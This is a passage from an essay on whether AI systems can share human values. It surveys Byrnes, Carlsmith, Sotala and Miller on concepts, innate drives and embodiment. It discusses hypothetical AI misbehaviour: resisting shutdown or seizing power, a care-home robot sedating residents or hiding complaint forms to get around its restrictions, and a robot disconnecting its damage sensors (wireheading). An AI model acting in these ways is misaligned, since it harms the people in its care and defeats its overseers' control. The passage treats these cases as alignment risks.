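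Ordinary disagreements also suggest that people can share concepts without sharing values. Two doctors may both understand pain, consent and death very well and still disagree about whether to help a patient die. Rane and colleagues observe that people disagree about values "strongly, and often violently", although they have much in common in how they see the world.

### Innate social drives

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, puts more weight on innate drives. In an online discussion, he imagined someone telling him about "ems" (human minds that run as computer programs) and asking his permission to make some. To decide whether he cared about their well-being, he would look for analogies and perhaps read some philosophy, but mostly he would notice which thoughts about ems triggered his innate caring reactions. He concluded that an AI with human-like innate drives would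 have human-like moral intuitions and would apply them to new situations as people do.

His view fits the evidence about psychopathy fairly well. People with similar bodies can have different social drives, and someone who feels little when others suffer may reason about their suffering without being moved by it. His view also fits the behavior of the simulated agents, which fed a hungry partner only after their designers had made the partner's need count as the agents' own.

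Another participant in the discussion replied that the AI doesn't need these drives itself and only has to model human reasoning well enough to work out what people would value. He also expected an AI that relied heavily on human-like reasoning to do something catastrophically stupid, as people are prone to do. In his example, someone with excellent values could cause a disaster by designing a cheap fusion generator without thinking to ask whether others could use the design to make a bomb.

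Byrnes thought that such a model of human reasoning would amount to a second AI with human drives inside the first. The outer AI would be redundant if the inner one never wanted to do anything bad or stupid, and if the inner one did, the outer one might not recognise the mistake and stop it. He thought that better training for inventors could reduce the risk from the fusion generator, but that no AI would be omniscient either. His opponent suspected that the part of the mind that produces human values could be separated from the rest of human reasoning.

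Neither side gives a humanoid body an important role, and a body wouldn't supply the drives that people get from their genes. Copying those drives faithfully would have both benefits and drawbacks, since people have innate tendencies towards spite and favouritism as well as kindness.

### How human-like safe motives have to be

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks whether an AI's motives have to be very human-like. His essay, published when he was about to start a job at the AI company Anthropic, responds to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They argue that current training methods give AIs a tangle of alien drives, which would lead a powerful AI to behave catastrophically.

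Carlsmith sees some reason to expect human-like concepts to influence an AI's motives. Evolution couldn't make people want to spread their genes as such, because until recently nobody had the concept of genetic fitness. A language model, by contrast, learns what people mean by "helpfulness", "harmlessness" and "honesty" very early in its development, so later training can draw on these concepts. He grants that an AI could understand them without being motivated by them, but thinks they are more likely to shape its motives if it learns them early.

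This is probably the best argument that shared concepts lead to shared values, although it shows only that good motives are more likely. It also favours learning from text, because a language model already has something like the concept of honesty when its makers begin to reward honest answers. A robot that started with only a body would have to form the concept from the rewards, and it might learn to avoid getting caught instead.

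Carlsmith still considers it quite plausible that today's AIs have strange motives and that future AIs will too. How much this matters depends on what people want the AI to do. If it were to shape the whole future without accepting correction, even a small error in its values could be disastrous. He would rather build AIs that follow instructions safely. Such an AI needs motives that reliably make it refuse, for example, to seize power or resist being switched off. These motives concern its own actions rather than long-term results, and they don't have to work the way a person's conscience does.

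For example, suppose a care home tells a robot to make its residents more content. If the robot pursues only that result and has a slightly wrong concept of contentment, it may sedate everyone. A robot that refuses to give any medicine without a prescription won't do this, however poorly it understands contentment. On this view, the measured differences between what models and people associate with abstract words may matter less than they first appear to.

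Carlsmith compares this to image recognition. Image recognition programs can make mistakes that no person would, especially on pictures altered to fool them, but they can still be reliable enough for practical use.

However, he acknowledges that an AI with other goals may find a way around its restrictions. For example, the robot in the care home might give nobody medicine but still hide the complaint forms. Alien motives also make it harder to predict what an AI will do in new situations, and he calls relying on smarter-than-human AIs with such motives "extremely dangerous". Human-like concepts would still help people anticipate which actions the AI would refuse, but they would be only one source of safety, alongside direct training to refuse dangerous actions.

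### Concepts that gain new dimensions

Even if an AI started with our concepts and acted according to them, it might later discover something those concepts don't cover. XLab's *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* (2024) points out that an agent's goals depend on its model of the world. An AI whose goal is to produce as many paper clips as possible needs a model that contains paper clips, and it is unclear how that goal could survive a radical change in the model.

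Sotala described a version of this problem in 2015. Following the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors, he treated a concept as a region in a space whose dimensions are qualities that people perceive. Blue, for instance, is a region in a space of hue, saturation and brightness. Learning can add a dimension to the space, and a concept that had clear boundaries before may have none along the new dimension.

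He gave the example of creatures in a flat world who have drawn a rectangle around a forbidden area. One day they discover height and have to decide whether the area is forbidden at every height or whether they may pass over it. The old rule doesn't settle this, because it covers only points of the form (x, y, 0). It is consistent both with a rule that forbids the area at every height and with one that forbids it only up to ten metres.

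Aircraft forced American law to decide whether landowners also controlled the air high above their land. Sotala guessed that people settled the question by considering their existing values. A plane that flew high enough did the owner no harm, and pilots could hardly have asked permission from everyone beneath them. Before radar, a ban on such flights would also have been almost impossible to enforce.

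A body would have helped with part of the decision about how high land ownership should extend. A plane that flies just above the roof wakes and frightens the family, while one at 10,000 metres is barely audible. If ownership exists partly to let people live undisturbed, then what they feel on the ground suggests roughly where it should end. An AI that had never lost sleep would have to learn this from people's complaints about noise, which are common.

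Sensation is a poor guide to harms that people can't feel. If a drone films someone's garden from too high up to be heard, the owner feels nothing at the time but may be furious to find the film online. Carbon monoxide can kill people who notice nothing. Congress also couldn't rely on any sensation to decide how much weight to give to travellers who would benefit from cheaper flights.

Advanced AI may raise questions even further from bodily experience. If a robot has a backup of its memory, it isn't obvious whether destroying the robot is like killing a person or like breaking a phone. No human has had a backup, so none has bodily experience of losing the memories formed since the last one. Byrnes's ems raise the same difficulty.

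Sotala tentatively proposed letting the AI extend a concept in whichever way best served what it had valued under its old model of the world. He thought that sensations such as hunger help to keep human values stable, but that an AI whose rewards depended only on sensations might tamper with them, a problem known as wireheading. A robot that understood harm as a signal from its damage sensors, for example, could disconnect the sensors and conclude that it had prevented all harm. A body alone would not rule this out, so he wanted the rewards to depend on the AI's model of the world as well, which would let it recognise the trick as self-deception.

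### Values that the brain doesn't represent

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, thinks AI alignment researchers focus too much on the brain's preferences. He regards the body's homeostatic targets, such as those for blood sugar and blood pressure, as implicit values, and argues that the brain doesn't consciously represent most of them. If it did, he says, people would have understood anatomy, hormones and the immune system centuries earlier.

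Under Miller's proposal, an AI would need to know a great deal about the particular bodies in its care. When a crash is unavoidable, a self-driving car can still choose how to brake and steer. Miller, a professor, would want it to protect his eyes, brain and hands. A dancer might care more about her knees and ankles, and a parent would want the car to protect the baby in the back seat first. If the car had access to medical records, it could also protect an elderly passenger's new hip. Miller warns that a hostile AI could use the same knowledge to injure people more efficiently.

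It is less clear that what the body regulates should count as a value. When someone diets, their body responds to losing fat as if food were scarce, even though they want to lose it. Miller suggests that AI systems should perhaps serve the interests of the genes in the testes and ovaries, but a couple who use contraception would presumably object. An AI therefore has to know what the body is doing and then ask the person what they want, so the brain still makes the final decision.

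Miller's argument also weakens the case for a humanoid body. People have always had bodies, yet they learned what hormones do from dissections and experiments rather than from feeling their own. A humanoid robot has no hormones, so it would have to learn about them from medical books and measurements, as doctors do.
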